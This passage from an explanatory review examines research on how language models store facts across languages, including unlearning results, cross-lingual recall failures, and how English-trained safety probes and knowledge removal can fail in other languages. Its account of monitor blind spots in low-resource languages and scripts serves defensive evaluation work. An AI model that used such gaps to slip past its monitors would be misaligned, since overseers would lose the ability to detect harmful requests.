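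The scores are presumably p-values from a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. Lizzo and Heck describe the comparison as being with the original model, but the original Llama 3 scores about 10⁻¹⁵ in English, and a model compared with itself would score 1. If so, a score above 0.1 means there was no clear difference from the model that never learned the facts. This is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it, since a small amount of remaining knowledge could go undetected.

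Low scores are also ambiguous, because they can mean either that the facts survived or that the method damaged the model. Gradient ascent scored about 10⁻²³ after destroying all of Llama 3's measured abilities, since a ruined model also differs from one that never learned the facts. UNLEARN did much less damage, but after it removed the facts in English, Llama 3 kept only 69 per cent of its measured ability in Hindi. Part of the failure in Hindi may therefore reflect damage rather than surviving facts.

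Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail outside the language used to remove the facts. In Llama 3, however, the six other methods also failed when both the removal and the test were in English, so their results provide little evidence about whether successful forgetting would have spread to other languages.

Removing the facts in several languages usually helped remove them in the language left out. Llama 4's score in Hindi rose to 0.123, higher than after removal in any other single language. Lizzo and Heck report an improvement for every language left out, but their figures include exceptions. In Aya 23, for example, the score for Spanish was 0.165 after removal in several other languages, compared with 0.248 after removal in English alone.

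The most informative experiment split the directions UNLEARN found into a part common to all languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder affected mainly that language. The paper's abstract says that removing the common part harmed all languages, but the results section reports that the models' other abilities stayed strong.

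Removing one language's remaining weights reportedly caused only a modest loss of general ability in that language, which suggests that these weights do more than handle the language and may also help store facts. Suppose that recalling a fact requires a total of 5, the common weights supply 4, and each language's remaining weights supply 2. Removing the common weights leaves every language with 2, so the fact can't be recalled in any of them. Removing only Hindi's remaining weights leaves Hindi with 4, which is too little for recall, while Italian still has 6. In such a model, no single set of weights holds the whole fact, and the weights to remove depend on whether the aim is to erase it from one language or all of them.

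This is better evidence of shared storage than the erasure of knowledge neurons, because here the models kept most of their other abilities. But the facts were invented, and the models learned them in extra training on closely parallel texts. A model may store facts differently if it learns them from unrelated English and Hindi documents, or from documents in only one of these languages.

### Why a model knows a fact in only one language

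If languages shared both the storage of facts and all the steps around it, a model that could recall a fact in English could also recall it in Italian. Recall can fail at three points. Before the shared stage, the model may not identify an unfamiliar name or the relation in the question. Within the shared stage, it may retrieve the wrong information. After the shared stage, it may produce the wrong word even though it retrieved the right answer.

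Lu and Eickhoff (2025) argue in *Paths Not Taken* that models answer questions in languages other than English by using a recall mechanism centred on English and then translating the result. They find two points of failure: sometimes a question doesn't engage this mechanism enough, and sometimes the translation back is wrong. They added two vectors to the model's internal states, which together raised accuracy in the weakest language by more than 35 per cent. The vectors were independent of language and dataset, so they couldn't have contained the missing answers, and at least some of the facts must already have been in the weights.

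In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the error to the shared stage. They studied two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?". In English, Qwen2.5 7B linked Faris to the United States and answered "Washington". In Italian, it linked her to Canada and answered "Toronto", which is not Canada's capital. The neurons for countries were largely the same in all the languages studied, and seven of the ten most important attention heads were common to Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. In the Italian run, a head that should have attended to the neurons for America attended to those for Canada. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to access it.

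Their main demonstration doesn't establish this. They amplified the America neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons in the Italian run, and the model answered "Washington". But a neuron for America represents a country, not the fact that Anna Faris is a citizen of it. Activating it supplied the information the model had failed to recall. The intervention would have worked equally well if the model had never learned her citizenship in any language.

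Retraining gives better evidence, though it is also mixed. Sun and colleagues trained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered wrongly in Japanese but correctly in English. The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions. The average covers eight languages.

| Trained part | English | Japanese | Italian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
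| Whole model | 12.3 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 17.6 |

Training a few heads in Japanese improved all eight languages, whereas training the whole model mainly helped Japanese and nearly halved accuracy in English. This fits a shared mechanism. But training the 100 heads ranked as least important produced about two thirds of the average gain, so the repair wasn't specific to the heads that supposedly caused the fault. Accuracy also rose in English, where the routing was supposed to be correct. The model may simply have become better at two-step questions. It still answered fewer than three in ten correctly in English, so most of its errors can't be due to differences between languages.

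According to Sun and colleagues, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that on single-step questions, models share knowledge across languages and make their errors in the last layers, when they adapt the answer to a particular language. The three accounts don't necessarily conflict, because models can fail at different stages on different questions, and a two-step question gives them more chances to look up the wrong thing.

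Some facts may also be missing from the weights, or stored too weakly for any route to reach. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, within each of eight languages, a model was more likely to recall a fact if it occurred more often in the training text. In Russian, recall was almost perfect for facts with more than 1,000 occurrences. This could mean that the model has to learn facts separately in each language. But a fact that is common in Russian text is often common in English text too, and frequent names are easier for the model to recognise and write. Comparing facts that are equally common in English but differ in how often they appear in Russian would separate these explanations. Facts that occur in only one language would separate them even more clearly.

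Patching could locate the fault for a particular question. Suppose a model gives Anna Faris's citizenship correctly in English but not in Italian. If replacing the Italian state for her name with the English one corrects the answer, the fault lies in how the model reads the name or adds information about her. If that doesn't help but replacing the state for the relation (citizenship) does, the fault lies in how the model processes the relation. If the middle layers of the Italian run contain the right country, and an experiment confirms that later layers can use it, the fault lies in how the model turns the country into an Italian answer. Without such a test, the model's answers don't show whether it has a shared store.

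### When a probe or safeguard carries over

Developers increasingly want to use hidden states to monitor models, for example by training a probe, a small classifier, to flag requests for help with a weapon. Much of the labelled data for such tools is in English. A processing stage shared across languages is a good reason to expect that a probe trained on the middle layers with English data will work in other languages, but it can still fail.

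Suppose the first number in a state is 2 for texts about weapons and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for English and −1 for French. A probe that flags positive values of

concept + k · language − (1 + k)

gives 1 for English texts about weapons and −1 for other English texts, whatever the value of k. With k = 0 it works equally well in French. With k = 1 it gives −1 and −3 in French and misses every weapon, while with k = −1 it gives 3 and 1 and flags everything. English examples alone can't distinguish these probes, even though the model represents the concept identically in both languages. A small set of French examples would reveal the problem. Since the two kinds of French text still differ by 2, moving the threshold would be enough to fix it.

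The first step is therefore to measure the probe's miss and false-alarm rates in each language, using texts that match in topic and differ only in the property of interest. Languages with little training text and unfamiliar scripts need the most attention, because the model may not bring them fully into the shared stage. A monitor that reads only the user's request could then miss a property that becomes clear once the model starts to translate or answer it. Checking the states during the answer as well would catch some of these cases.

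A safeguard that steers the model needs a separate check, because a direction that a probe can use to detect a concept may not change the model's output. Developers have to test whether the same vector works in each language without affecting harmless text.

Removing dangerous knowledge is the hardest case, because it depends on what the weights still store. A model that no longer gives a fact in English may have lost only the ability to retrieve it from English prompts. Lizzo and Heck's results suggest testing removal in every language the model handles, and in more than one script for languages written in several. The tests should include paraphrases and questions that need the fact as an intermediate step, because a model can fail to state a fact directly and still use it. They should also measure unrelated knowledge in each language, since a model that answers nothing correctly in Hindi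 will appear to have forgotten the dangerous knowledge.
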